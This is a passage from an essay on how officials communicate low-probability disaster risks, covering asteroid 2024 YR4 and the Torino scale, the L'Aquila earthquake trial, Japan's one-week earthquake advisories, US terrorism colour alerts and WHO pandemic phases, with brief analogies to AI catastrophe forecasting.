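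It is unclear whether the public understands it that way. About four years after the scale's adoption, Mulligan and Chapman observed that critics had focused on its technical weaknesses and neglected whether it informed people. The rewording did not settle the question. Binzel and his colleagues had consulted astronomers about it, but MIT News mentions no test on lay readers. The public also had almost no experience of the middle of the scale when 2024 YR4 reached level 3 in January 2025, because no asteroid had risen above level 2 in the twenty years after Apophis.

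## Asteroid 2024 YR4: the scale in use

On 27 December 2024, a telescope in Chile that searches for asteroids for NASA found one that had passed the Earth two days earlier, at 2.2 times the distance of the Moon. It was growing fainter as it moved away. Its brightness suggested a width of 40 to 90 metres, large enough to devastate a city. Three centres calculate asteroid orbits independently: CNEOS in California, a European Space Agency (ESA) centre in Italy, and a private Italian service called NEODyS. All three found that the asteroid, soon named 2024 YR4, had about a 0.05% chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032.

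*Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) gives the fullest account of the next two months. NASA's planetary defence office ordered the review of its own work, and Todd Borzych, an American air force colonel on a fellowship there, interviewed 36 specialists and went through about 900 emails. He writes that the asteroid rated 1 on the Torino scale within days. Such ratings usually return to 0 quickly, but this time the impact probability rose for seven weeks and then fell sharply within a week. The table gives CNEOS's figures.

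| Date | Chance of impact in 2032 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | About 0.05% | Discovery |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% | NASA and ESA met to discuss the rise |
| 27 January | 1.2% | All three centres passed 1%; the Torino rating went from 1 to 3 |
| 7 February | 2.3% | The probability had nearly doubled in eleven days |
| 18 February | 3.1% | Peak |
| 19 February | 1.5% | Large telescopes supplied new observations |
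| 24 February | 0.004% | Official all-clear |

### Why the probability rose before it fell

The probability of an impact is roughly the share that the Earth covers of the region where the asteroid might be. Imagine that region as a line 1,000,000 kilometres long, with the asteroid equally likely to be anywhere on it. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so if it lies on the line, the probability is

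12,700 / 1,000,000 ≈ 1.3%.

New observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres, and the Earth is still on it:

12,700 / 400,000 ≈ 3.2%.

Further observations shorten the line to 100,000 kilometres. The Earth now lies beyond its end, so the probability of impact is zero. The asteroid's course never changed. In reality the region is denser in the middle, and Georgia Tech's *How Do Scientists Calculate the Probability That an Asteroid Could Hit Earth?* draws it as a shrinking ellipse, but the effect is the same.

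Astronomers aren't overstating the danger when they publish a figure of 3%, even if they expect it to fall to zero. Suppose the next observations will halve the 400,000-kilometre line. The Earth has about an even chance of lying on the half that remains. If it does, the probability doubles to 6.4%, and if it doesn't, it drops to zero, so the average is still 3.2%. Five halvings in a row would cut the line to about the width of the Earth, and the chance that the Earth stays on it every time is 1 in 32, or about 3%.

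An asteroid that was going to hit would therefore have produced the same rise in January. While the figure stood at 2.3%, Juan Cano of ESA publicly explained that the probability would increase "until the moment when the Earth falls out of that uncertainty region", as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Astronomers Raise Odds of Asteroid Impact in 2032 to 2.3 Percent*. He was right, but he was describing only the likely outcome, a miss. On 4 February, Davide Farnocchia, who did much of the orbit work at CNEOS, told colleagues in *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* that the probability would likely drop below 0.1%, but in the worst case would exceed 20%. It might also stop changing, because the asteroid would be too faint to see from the ground after early April and would not be visible again until 2028.

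*Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) reports that moonlight stopped observations from 9 to 15 February. Astronomers then needed some of the world's largest telescopes to measure the asteroid's position, and those measurements placed the Earth outside the region where the asteroid was expected to pass.

Radar might have avoided the months of waiting. The Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico had collapsed in 2020, and the operators of the remaining one, at Goldstone in California, did not learn about the asteroid in time during the holidays. Farnocchia told Borzych that the two radars together could have achieved better accuracy within a week of discovery than telescopes reached in months. Much of the public alarm therefore resulted from missing equipment, and better wording could not have prevented it.

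### The 1% threshold

In 1998 Brian Marsden decided on his own to announce 1997 XF11. By 2025 the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) had a rule: it would issue a warning for any object more than about 10 metres wide with more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) traces the rule to criteria that it and a sister group of space agencies had reported to a United Nations committee. They had chosen the 1% threshold before anyone knew of 2024 YR4, so nobody could fairly accuse them of picking it to publicise this asteroid or hush it up.

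The rule created a practical problem because the three centres might pass 1% on different days. Around 21 January, CNEOS had the probability at 0.5%, ESA at 0.99% and NEODyS at 0.89%. Their analysts held technical meetings over the next two days to compare how they weighted the observations and which they rejected. According to Farnocchia's slides, they concluded that minor differences were fine, "but 1% should be crossed at the same time". All three crossed it on 27 January. This coordination made the warning clearer but the centres somewhat less independent, although each kept its own method and their figures at the peak still ranged from 2.3% to 3.1%.

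That range is tiny compared with the spread in AI forecasting, where the specialists' and superforecasters' 2022 estimates of extinction risk differed by a factor of eight. The three centres applied well-understood physics to the same published measurements. There would be no such common figure for a 1% rule on AI catastrophe, because some forecasters would say the risk passed the threshold years ago and others that it never will.

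NASA sent its notices in stages. At 8:56 p.m. on 28 January, Kelly Fast, the acting planetary defence officer, emailed the agency's leaders and the federal emergency agency. A minute later she emailed the White House science office, the Space Force and the State Department, among others. The next day NASA's acting head spoke to other agencies by video call, and a wider group of departments received the notice. That evening Fast, acting for IAWN, formally warned the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, where space agencies consider how to stop an asteroid. The UN office sent the warning to member states on 30 January.

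The notices to American agencies included the sentence "This is not an exercise." Officials had good reason to add it, since they knew asteroid warnings mainly from drills and IAWN had never issued a real one. 2024 YR4 interrupted one of the planning group's drills. NASA later used the phrase in the title of a documentary, *Planetary Defenders: This Is Not an Exercise*.

The planning group also had a threshold: a possible impact within 50 years, a probability above 1% and a width above 50 metres. The asteroid probably met all three conditions, but on 5 February the group said it was too early to recommend space missions and decided to wait until the asteroid faded from view. Its criteria were only guidance, so the agencies had committed to telling people at 1% but remained free to decide how to respond. At a meeting on 4 February, IAWN (2025) also decided when it would issue its next notice: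 if the probability rose above 10%, if it fell below 1%, or if it was still above 1% when the asteroid disappeared from view. The second condition led to the all-clear on 24 February.

### What the agencies said and left out

NASA said little at first because it did not want to overdramatise an asteroid that would very probably miss Earth. But CNEOS posts its impact probabilities online, so NASA could not keep the matter quiet, and on 22 January Fast warned a superior that the public might notice before the figure reached 1%. NASA published its first summary on 29 January. ESA released more information somewhat earlier, and a few outlets wrongly concluded that NASA was not involved.

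Richard Moissl, ESA's planetary defence chief, said journalists were by then "showering" the agency with questions. He advised European colleagues to give the known facts, avoid speculation, and point out that a 1% chance of impact also means a 99% chance of no impact. ESA did the same at the United Nations, where it put the chance of a safe passage at more than 98%. This is framing in the strict sense, because both figures describe the same risk. It helps people who have heard only that an asteroid "could hit". It can also reassure them too much, since few people would board an aircraft with a 99% chance of landing safely.

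NASA's wording is harder to defend. When the probability reached 2.3%, its Asteroid Watch account called this "still an extremely low possibility". JOE (2025), a British news site, quoted the post in an article saying that NASA had doubled the odds. By Farnocchia's estimate, an asteroid of this size hits the Earth about once in 5,000 years. If one in a hundred of those that reach a 1% probability goes on to hit, astronomers should see one reach 1% about every 50 years. Few readers would have guessed from the post that this was so unusual.

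NASA also declined to publish a map of where the asteroid might land. The possible sites formed a long, narrow corridor, and a map of it would have left out the much larger region of space where the asteroid could pass harmlessly. Lindley Johnson, Fast's predecessor, asked other organisations to hold back too. An amateur published a corridor anyway, which Borzych considers fairly accurate for the time. A newspaper then redrew it to cross several countries that were not on the original, and smaller papers copied the mistake. NASA's reasoning about the missing context was sound, but its decision left readers with no official map to check others against. The corridor crossed cities including Lagos and Mumbai, according to Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth’s Defenses*, and people living along it had an obvious interest in seeing it.

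The same article describes a more serious omission, which is that the agencies said little about how hard the asteroid would be to deflect. NASA had changed an asteroid's orbit in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into it. But simulations at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, suggested that one such collision could push a 90-metre asteroid clear of the Earth only if it happened ten years ahead, and less than eight remained. Patrick Michel, a member of IAWN's steering committee, said the difficulty was "something we didn't really say to the public", because specialists were fairly sure that the risk would go away. Nobody had promised that deflection would be easy, so this was not false reassurance. But if the probability had climbed to 20%, the agencies would have had to explain why they had not mentioned the difficulty sooner.

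### Was it a success?

Borzych judges the episode "generally a public relations success", citing the openness and accuracy of what NASA and ESA released. He found that most coverage was factual and that a small fraction was sensationalized or contained errors. He also examined 70 major articles and found that they gave substantial credit to NASA, ESA and the orbit specialists.

Praise in the press is a poor measure of public understanding, because an article can praise NASA and still leave its readers mistaken about the danger. Borzych worked in the office he was reviewing, his interviewees were people involved in planetary defence, and he did not survey the public. He also records that reporters kept asking why the probability was changing, twenty years after astronomers had reworded the Torino scale partly to answer that question. Still, the probabilities published in 2025 were right for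 the evidence available, whereas the front pages in 1998 reported a danger that the data did not support.

Nobody appears to have published a survey of how people understood the warning. Wier and McAleavy (2026), in *Preparedness Stakeholder Perception of Near-Earth Object Risk*, describe research on public perception of the hazard as limited. Their study will include a questionnaire for the public, and they will begin interviewing emergency managers and asteroid specialists in spring 2027. Many memories of February 2025 will have faded by then.

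Toshi Hirabayashi, an asteroid specialist at Georgia Tech, has a less favorable impression of the communication than NASA does. He concluded from his students' and colleagues' questions that they had received accurate information but could not always tell what it meant. He suggests waiting for more data before making an announcement, or finding a better measure than the probability alone. Waiting would be difficult when the figures are already online, and it would revive the suspicion of secrecy that astronomers had worked to avoid. Finding a better measure is more promising, although the Torino scale was itself an attempt at one.

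Melamed, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *Popular Impact*, surveyed 2,997 people in the United States and Britain and found that those with less trust in scientists thought an asteroid impact more likely. The finding is only a correlation and predates 2024 YR4, but it suggests that the most worried people may be the least reassured when a scientist tells them they are "99% safe".

### The Moon, and news that outlived the danger

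The Moon remained in the region of the asteroid's possible positions as the Earth left it. The chance of a lunar impact in 2032 was 1.7% on 24 February 2025 and reached 4.3% by June, higher than the peak figure for the Earth. *Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) estimates that the collision would have released about 6.5 megatons and left a crater a kilometre wide. Debris could have threatened satellites. The Torino scale covers only the Earth, and neither IAWN nor NASA's planetary defence office had instructions to monitor impacts on the Moon, so this risk had no Torino level and no threshold for issuing a notice.

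The James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid in February 2026, when it was far too faint for any telescope on the ground, and ruled out a lunar impact in 2032. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that before the new observations, the predicted position had a standard error of 23,000 kilometres, and the strip of positions that led to a lunar impact was 2,630 kilometres wide and close to the best estimate. Afterwards, the standard error was 720 kilometres and the best estimate lay about 20,000 kilometres outside the strip. The same calculation ruled out any impact on the Earth for the next hundred years.

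Some news reports missed the all-clear. On 30 June 2026 *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, a Russian government newspaper, quoted an astronomer who called 2024 YR4 the most dangerous asteroid for the Earth and gave it a 0.0017% chance of hitting in 2032. In September the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24 ran the headline *Earth is in the clear, but 'city killer' asteroid could still hit the moon*. Two examples don't show how common the error was, but they do show that an all-clear can take far longer to spread than a warning.

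### More asteroids, more alerts

The Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile and NASA's NEO Surveyor space telescope should together find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as present surveys do. Richard Binzel, who devised the Torino scale, told Scientific American that episodes like this one would become routine. Griffin drew the same conclusion in *Why we should get used to being worried about asteroids*, published in The Independent. The specialists Borzych consulted were less certain, and their estimates of future level 1 ratings ranged from several a year to one a month, because better telescopes will also rule out many impacts sooner.

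High ratings should stay rare. Farnocchia calculates that however many asteroids astronomers find, those as large as 2024 YR4 should pass a 1% chance of impact only about twice a century, though smaller ones, which hit more often, will add to the total. Most of the increase in ratings should therefore come at level 1, where the scale's official advice is that the public need not pay attention. NASA has begun to treat such cases as a matter for specialists. When asteroid 2025 FA22 reached level 1 in April 2025, with a probability that Deen and Lam put at 1 in 8,300, IAWN's staff tested an automatic alert to themselves and NASA's planetary defence office. CNEOS has proposed that NASA approve the release of basic facts in advance, such as the current probability and Torino level, so that they can go online without waiting for managers to sign off.

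A warning that lasted for years would be harder to handle than the alarm over 2024 YR4, which ended when the risk quickly fell to zero. Small asteroids fade quickly, and de Wit and colleagues expect new surveys to find more of them than ground-based telescopes can follow. One could disappear from view with a 2% chance of hitting a city and stay at level 3 for years. Officials would then have to keep the public informed with no new observations to report.

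## Earthquakes: L'Aquila's false reassurance and Japan's advisories

Unlike the astronomers tracking 2024 YR4, seismologists cannot expect further observations to show whether a disaster is coming. They cannot measure the stresses on a fault deep underground well enough to predict when it will break, so a warning ends either with an earthquake or with a slow return to the usual level of risk. In March 2009, despite this uncertainty, an Italian official told the public in L'Aquila, a city in central Italy, that there was no danger. Six days later an earthquake killed 309 people.

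### Three months of tremors

Small earthquakes became more frequent around L'Aquila in January 2009, and some schools evacuated their pupils. In February Gioacchino Giuliani, a technician at a nearby physics laboratory, began predicting earthquakes from levels of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground, which he measured with detectors he had designed. The media reported his predictions widely, and some people left their towns. After the disastrous earthquake that followed, the American seismologist Thomas Jordan chaired an international commission on earthquake forecasting. In *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, Jordan (2013) counts at least two false alarms among Giuliani's predictions and finds no hard evidence that he gave anyone a valid prediction of that earthquake.

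Government scientists replied to Giuliani that nobody had a proven way to predict earthquakes, that swarms of small tremors were common in the region, and that a large earthquake remained improbable. All of this was correct, but people kept worrying, so the Civil Protection Department, Italy's disaster agency, sent its scientific advisers, the Major Risks Commission, to meet in L'Aquila on 31 March. In a wiretapped phone call before the meeting, the department's head, Guido Bertolaso, told a local official that it was "more of a media operation" meant to "reassure the public". He said the experts would explain that a hundred magnitude 4 tremors were better than silence because they released energy.

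Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, who was not a seismologist, told a press conference before the meeting that, according to scientists, "there is no danger, because there is an ongoing discharge of energy". The experts themselves concluded more carefully that there was no reason to treat a run of small tremors as "a sure predictor of a strong event". Jordan considers that statement correct but incomplete.

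The energy argument fails on simple arithmetic. Each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so the earthquake of 6 April, at magnitude 6.3, released

10^(1.5 × 2.3) ≈ 2,800

times as much as a tremor of magnitude 4. A hundred such tremors would have released less than 4% of its energy. Earthquakes also trigger other earthquakes, so a swarm is a reason to think a large one more likely.

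Shortly before 11 p.m. on 5 April, a magnitude 3.9 tremor shook the city. Vincenzo Vittorini discussed with his wife and nine-year-old daughter whether to spend the night outside, as people in that part of Italy customarily do after tremors. He remembered the official assurances that each shock made a big one less likely, and persuaded them to stay indoors. A few hours later their building collapsed, killing his wife, his daughter and five other people.

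### What the courts punished

In October 2012 a court in L'Aquila convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The charges concerned what the defendants had said. Prosecutors accused them of a "generic and ineffective" risk assessment and of giving out incomplete and contradictory information, and argued that this had led residents to give up their usual precautions. Scientific societies around the world had nonetheless protested since the indictments that Italy was prosecuting people for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do. In his 943 pages of reasons, the trial judge, Marco Billi, held that the defendants' "conscious and uncritical" part in Bertolaso's media operation made their guilt worse, according to Physics World.

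In November 2014, an appeal court acquitted the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, which Mackinnon (2014) reported was suspended. It convicted him over only some of the 29 deaths in the case, presumably because it did not accept that his words had influenced every victim. According to *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated* (Cartlidge, 2015), the judges called the reasoning behind the scientists' convictions "uncertain and fallacious". A year later, Italy's supreme court upheld the acquittals and, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015), De Bernardinis's conviction. This left De Bernardinis, the official who had publicly played down the danger, as the only person punished.

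The acquittals do not settle whether the scientists should have spoken up. The appeal prosecutor, Romolo Como, pointed out that one of them had asked the others at the meeting what they thought of the energy idea, and none had answered. *Updated: Appeals court overturns manslaughter convictions of six* quotes Como's question to the court: "Why didn't anyone object to this?" Jordan sees no merit in the prosecution and blames a confusion of roles, arguing that scientific advisers should supply objective information about the hazard and officials should weigh the drawbacks of precautions. That is a sensible rule for who decides whether to evacuate a city, but it leaves open who should correct an official who gets the science wrong.

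Many residents never accepted the outcome. When the appeal judges announced their verdict, people outside the courtroom shouted "shame" and said the state had acquitted itself, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*.

### A hundredfold increase to less than 1%

By Jordan's estimate, the swarm had raised the probability of a large earthquake near L'Aquila by perhaps as much as 100 times, yet a large earthquake was still very unlikely. An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose that a destructive earthquake strikes a town once in 250 years on average. There are about 13,000 weeks in 250 years, so the chance in an ordinary week is

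1 / 13,000 ≈ 0.008%.

A swarm multiplies this by 100:

100 × 1 / 13,000 = 1 / 130 ≈ 0.8%.

An official in this town could truthfully say that the danger is a hundred times greater than usual, or that there is a 99.2% chance that nothing will happen this week. Residents may flee if they hear only the first figure, or ignore a real change in risk if they hear only the second.

People given both figures still have to work out what to do. On average, a precaution is worth taking in such a week if the harm it would prevent in an earthquake is more than 130 times the burden of taking it. A family in an old stone house might reasonably decide to sleep in the car. Evacuating the whole town for a week would be much harder to justify, because the authorities would have to do it about 130 times for each time an earthquake came.

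The same arithmetic makes denial tempting. An official who announced "no danger" during every such swarm would be right 129 times out of 130, and the alarmist would look foolish each time. In the remaining case, people would have died after following the official's advice. An official who says "about 0.8%, far above normal" can't discredit the alarmist as easily, but an earthquake would not contradict that statement.

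Jordan thinks that Giuliani's predictions drew the authorities into giving a yes-or-no answer about whether a larger earthquake would hit. They could have rejected his method without giving one, by saying that radon did not show an earthquake was coming but that the swarm had raised the risk. A government facing someone who predicts an AI catastrophe by a certain year can likewise call the prediction unfounded without calling the danger imaginary. It would have more trouble giving the small probability, however, because it has nothing like the seismologists' catalogues of past earthquakes.

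### Publishing forecasts in quiet times

Weeks after the disaster, the Italian government appointed Jordan's International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting, made up of ten scientists from nine countries. It published its conclusions that October in *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2009). The commission distinguished a prediction, a statement that an earthquake will or will not happen in a given place and period, from a forecast, which gives a probability between zero and one. It found no reliable method for short-term prediction, using radon or anything else. Forecasts were possible because earthquakes cluster in ways that follow simple statistical rules. Larger earthquakes are more likely to set off others, and the effect fades with time.

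The commission's main advice on communication was to publish these forecasts continuously, including when the probability was low. People would then get used to the number rising and falling, and could compare it with earlier forecasts in a crisis. Jordan adds that agencies should avoid introducing a new kind of information during an emergency. If L'Aquila's residents had been reading a weekly forecast for years, they would have had a basis for interpreting a jump from 0.008% to 0.8%, and Giuliani would have had less of a gap in official information to fill. The asteroid community's public list of possible impacts works in much the same way.

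Italy, New Zealand and the United States have since developed forecasting systems of this kind, though their usefulness is less certain than the logic behind them. Jordan conceded that nobody had convincingly shown how much short-term forecasts add to ordinary hazard maps, or systematically studied what people should do when the probability of an earthquake is high for the area but low in absolute terms. As the seismologist Leila Mizrahi says, the models also still fail to give large earthquakes a high probability beforehand.

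Long-term warnings also matter more for saving lives than short-term ones. In 2004, five years before the earthquake, Italy's national hazard map placed the L'Aquila area among the most dangerous in the country. The commission called strict building codes and strengthening old buildings the most effective protection available.

### Japan's one-week advisories

Japan's government issues official warnings based on small probabilities. On 9 March 2011, a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck off the country's northeastern coast. Two days later a magnitude 9.0 earthquake hit nearby, and the disaster killed nearly 20,000 people. Yasumoto (2026), in *Residents' Responses to the August 2024 Nankai Trough Earthquake Information*, explains that researchers then searched worldwide records and found other cases in which an earthquake of about magnitude 7 preceded one of magnitude 8 or more within a week.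 The government used this finding in two advisory systems, one for the Nankai Trough, off the Pacific coast of central and southwestern Japan, and one for the seas off Hokkaido and Sanriku in the north. When a strong earthquake occurs in either zone, officials ask people to take extra care for a week in case a giant one follows.

| Advisory issued | Zone | Magnitude of first earthquake | Stated chance of a giant one within a week | Surveyed residents who had heard of it |
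|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 August 2024 | Nankai Trough | 7.1 | One in several hundred | 83% |
| 9 December 2025 | Hokkaido and Sanriku | 7.5 | About one in a hundred | 77% |
| 20 April 2026 | Hokkaido and Sanriku | 7.7 | About one in a hundred | 87% |

The government's long-term estimate for the Nankai Trough in August 2024 was a 70% to 80% chance of a giant earthquake within 30 years. If the risk is the same every week, a 75% chance over 30 years, or about 1,565 weeks, works out at

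1 − 0.25^(1/1,565) ≈ 0.09% a week,

or about one in 1,100. The advisory therefore described a risk a few times higher than normal, a much smaller relative increase than at L'Aquila. The notice that went to residents of Ehime Prefecture, *Requests Following the Hyuganada Sea Earthquake and Nankai Trough Megaquake Advisory* (2024), gave no number. It called the risk "relatively higher than usual", asked people to prepare in case, and warned that the week might pass without anything happening.

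This first advisory, issued at the height of the summer holidays, caused a lot of confusion. The prime minister cancelled a trip to Central Asia, some seaside towns closed their beaches, and hotels lost bookings. In a Cabinet Office survey reported by Jiji Press, more than 60% of the municipalities at risk said they had been unsure how to respond.

Most residents changed little. In a University of Tokyo survey of 5,600 people, about 20% checked their stocks of food and water, 2.1% changed travel plans and 21% did nothing (Jiji Press, *20 Pct Take No Action over Nankai Trough Quake Warning*, 2024). Naoya Sekiya, a professor at the university's disaster information centre, called the message ambiguous and thought people had paid more attention to the assurance that they could carry on with daily life than to the request to take care. Ohtani and Hayashi, in *Effectiveness Evaluation of the Nankai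 Trough Earthquake Extra Information*, also found that the advisory had little effect on preparedness.

The northern system was first used after a magnitude 7.5 earthquake struck off Aomori at 11:15 p.m. on 8 December 2025. By 2 a.m. officials were announcing an advisory for 182 municipalities in seven prefectures. They stressed that it was, in the words of AP (2025), "not a prediction", and put the probability at about 1%. They asked residents to recheck everyday precautions, such as fixing furniture to walls. They also asked them to keep emergency supplies with them and be ready to flee at once for one week, while work, school and business carried on.

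The December advisory caused little disruption. The Cabinet Office's *Improving the Response to the Hokkaido–Sanriku Subsequent Earthquake Advisory* (2026) reports that, of 101 companies operating in the area, two mentioned cancelled bookings and two had suspended some transport routes. Clearer instructions may have helped, but an advisory in a cold week in December would disrupt fewer holidays than one in August anyway.

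In the same report's survey of 3,500 residents, 24% had checked or stocked up on food and water, but only 8% had kept themselves ready to flee immediately, the special precaution officials most wanted. Another 35% had made no preparations before or during the advisory. After the second northern advisory, in April 2026, the Cabinet Office's follow-up, *The Response to the Hokkaido–Sanriku Subsequent Earthquake Advisory* (2026), found that more people had heard of the system and fewer felt confused. All 189 local governments reported no major disruption, but the share of people who had made no preparations before or during the advisory was still 35%.

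No giant earthquake followed any of the three advisories. If the stated figures were right, the chance of that was nearly 98%. Japan's officials have therefore not faced the test that L'Aquila's officials failed. Nobody knows whether people who had lost relatives in a tsunami would accept "about one in a hundred" as a fair warning.

Japanese officials have tried to change how people think of a quiet week after an advisory. In Japanese, a false alarm is a *karaburi*, a swing that misses the ball. The Cabinet Office prefers to call the December advisory a *suburi*, a practice swing. People in Rikuzentakata, a city devastated by the 2011 tsunami, seem willing to see it that way. *Awareness Rises to 58%* (2026), in the local newspaper Tohkai Shimpo, reports a city survey in which 90% of respondents wanted the advisories to continue, although 31% had done nothing during the one in April. Yoshio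 Nakamura, who heads the city's disaster office, expects residents to grow used to advisories that pass without incident. He is watching to see whether they make a habit of checking their preparations each time or come to assume that they need do nothing.

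## Terrorism colours and pandemic phases: two alert scales that were replaced

The United States abandoned its colour-coded terrorism levels in 2011, after nine years. Unlike Japan's earthquake advisories, which come with instructions and end after a week, the levels had neither instructions nor a set end date. The World Health Organization (WHO) dropped its six pandemic phases after the influenza pandemic of 2009. Critics of both scales accused officials of raising the level for reasons other than the danger.

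### Five colours, three of them used

The American system began in March 2002, six months after the attacks of September 11. It had five levels: low (green), guarded (blue), elevated (yellow), high (orange) and severe (red). *Homeland Security Presidential Directive-3* (Bush, 2002) defined these levels mostly with other adjectives, such as a "significant" risk of attacks for yellow and a "high" risk for orange. It suggested measures for federal agencies, such as closer surveillance of important sites at yellow, but none for ordinary people.

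The country started at yellow, and officials never lowered it to blue or green. They raised the level eight times.

| Period | Level | Where it applied | Main reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–24 September 2002 | Orange | Whole country | Possible attacks on the anniversary of September 11 |
| 7–27 February 2003 | Orange | Whole country | Reports of al-Qaeda plans against hotels and apartment buildings |
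| 17 March–16 April 2003 | Orange | Whole country | Expected retaliation for the invasion of Iraq |
| 20–30 May 2003 | Orange | Whole country | Bombings in Saudi Arabia and Morocco |
| 21 December 2003–9 January 2004 | Orange | Whole country | More intelligence reports than usual before the holidays |
| 1 August–10 November 2004 | Orange | Financial firms in and around New York and in Washington | Unusually specific information about targets |
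| 7 July–12 August 2005 | Orange | Public transport | Bombings in London |
| From 10 August 2006 | Red for flights from Britain until 13 August, orange for all others | Aviation | A plot that British police had broken up |

The political scientists Shapiro and Cohen, who studied the system in 2007, found that its designers had sensibly planned for federal agencies and local governments to spend a year working out what each would do at each alert level. Almost none did, presumably because each expected others to do it, and the colours went into use without the instructions.

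In May 2003 an advisory issued with an orange alert listed nuclear plants, dams, petrol stations, bridges, tunnels and banks among the possible targets, and suggested that businesses consider installing caller ID. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2004), an audit for Congress, reported that federal agencies and states generally received neither specific threat information nor guidance when the level rose from yellow to orange. According to the Transparency Policy Project, 16 of the 24 federal agencies surveyed for the audit had first learned of a change from the media. In polls from 2003, 73% of the public could name the current colour, but only 9% had changed their routines because of an alert.

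The reasons for changing the level were also thin. An earlier government plan had specified what kind of intelligence would trigger each alert level, but the colour code had no such criteria. In September 2003 the Department of Homeland Security adopted an internal rule to raise the level only on credible, detailed evidence of an imminent attack on American soil. In July 2005 it raised the level for public transport, although its secretary, Michael Chertoff, said there was no specific, credible information suggesting such an attack.

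### Did politicians use the alerts?

In February 2003 the department attributed a return to yellow to new intelligence and the end of the Hajj. An anonymous official gave reporters another reason: the government wanted room to raise the level when the Iraq war began without going to red and closing public buildings. By August 2004, during a presidential election campaign, about 40% of Americans thought politics at least partly explained the increases.

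Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, later added to the suspicion. The alert of 1 August 2004, just after the Democratic convention, praised President Bush's leadership against terrorism. The Los Angeles Times' *Did the Bush White House slant terror alerts to defeat John Kerry?* (2009) reports that the White House had asked for the passage and that Ridge regretted including it. Ridge also wrote in a memoir that two cabinet members, John Ashcroft and Donald Rumsfeld, had pressed for a higher level days before the election, after Osama bin Laden released a video. He wrote, "I wondered, 'Is this about security or politics?'" The level did not change. ABC News' *Ridge backpedals on pressure to raise terror alert level* reports that Ridge then denied meaning to accuse anyone, and that Rumsfeld's spokesman called the story "nonsense".

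Researchers disagree about whether the warnings helped Bush politically. The sociologist Robb Willer compared 26 federal terrorism warnings with 131 Gallup polls taken between February 2001 and May 2004 (New York Sun, *Election Desk*). Bush's approval rose by an average of 2.75 percentage points after a warning. Davis and Silver (2004), in *The Threat of Terrorism, Presidential Approval, and the 2004 Election*, used two national surveys and eleven in Michigan. They found that orange alerts made people more worried but had no effect on approval, and that by the spring of 2004 the most worried people were less likely to approve of Bush.

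Neither result shows what officials intended. Whitaker's *Terrorism warnings as strategic appeals* comes closer, finding that warnings tended to come when the president's approval was low. But this is only a correlation over two and a half years, and in Whitaker's experiments people's reactions to news about terrorist threats were unrelated to their approval of the president. The evidence for deliberate manipulation is suggestive at best. Still, the department had no good way to rebut the charge, because it had never published criteria for its levels. The astronomers who issued the warning about 2024 YR4, by contrast, could point to a threshold they had set years before.

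### Alerts that expire

In July 2009 the new secretary, Janet Napolitano, gave a task force 60 days to review the colours. Government Executive's *Task force proposes new three-level alert system* (2009) quotes the task force as finding at best "indifference" to the system and at worst "a disturbing lack of public confidence". Police and other emergency services had found the levels reasonably useful, according to the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009). Task force members split evenly on whether to keep colours or any other gradations. If Napolitano kept gradations, the members wanted three levels instead of five, alerts for particular places or industries, and a public debriefing after each alert.

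Napolitano went further and abolished the standing level. It had not changed for nearly five years, staying at orange for aviation and yellow for everything else, and she told reporters that it had "faded in utility, except for late-night comics" (Washington Times, 2011). Under the new system, the department issues an alert only when it has information about a credible threat. The alert is either "elevated" or, for a specific and impending attack, "imminent". The White House's *New National Terrorism Advisory System* (2011) said that each alert would summarise the threat, list steps people could take and carry an end date.

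The threshold turned out to be very high. By December 2015 the department had never issued an alert, so it added a milder "bulletin" for general trends (Department of Homeland Security, *Update to the National Terrorism Advisory System*). The department's *National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin* (2025), issued that June over the conflict with Iran, was to expire on 22 September.

When American forces attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, the department issued nothing in the first two days. A funding gap had stopped it from updating the website. HSToday's *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026), an opinion piece by the security consultant Charles Sowell, called the silence hard to justify. People had complained that the colours were always on, but without a standing level the public cannot tell whether silence means that officials think the threat is low or that nobody has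 updated the page.

### Phase 6 for a milder flu

WHO's phases rated how far a new influenza virus had spread. In the version published in April 2009, phases 1 to 3 covered viruses that circulated mainly in animals and infected few people. Phase 4 meant that a virus was passing between people well enough to cause outbreaks in a community. Phase 5 required such outbreaks in two countries of the same WHO region, and phase 6 required them in at least one more country in another region. The phases did not take into account how ill the virus made people, so a virus that killed one patient in 50 would be given the same phase as one that killed one in 10,000 if they spread equally far.

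That same month a new strain of H1N1 influenza, known as swine flu, appeared in Mexico and the United States. After alarming early reports of deaths among young adults in Mexico, WHO raised its alert to phase 4 on 27 April and phase 5 two days later. By May most cases elsewhere looked mild, and Britain, Japan and other countries urged WHO to consider severity before raising the alert again. Margaret Chan, WHO's director-general, declared phase 6 on 11 June, with nearly 30,000 confirmed cases in 74 countries, and described the pandemic as moderate. The declaration was correct by WHO's definition, but people who heard that a pandemic had reached the highest level could reasonably expect mass death.

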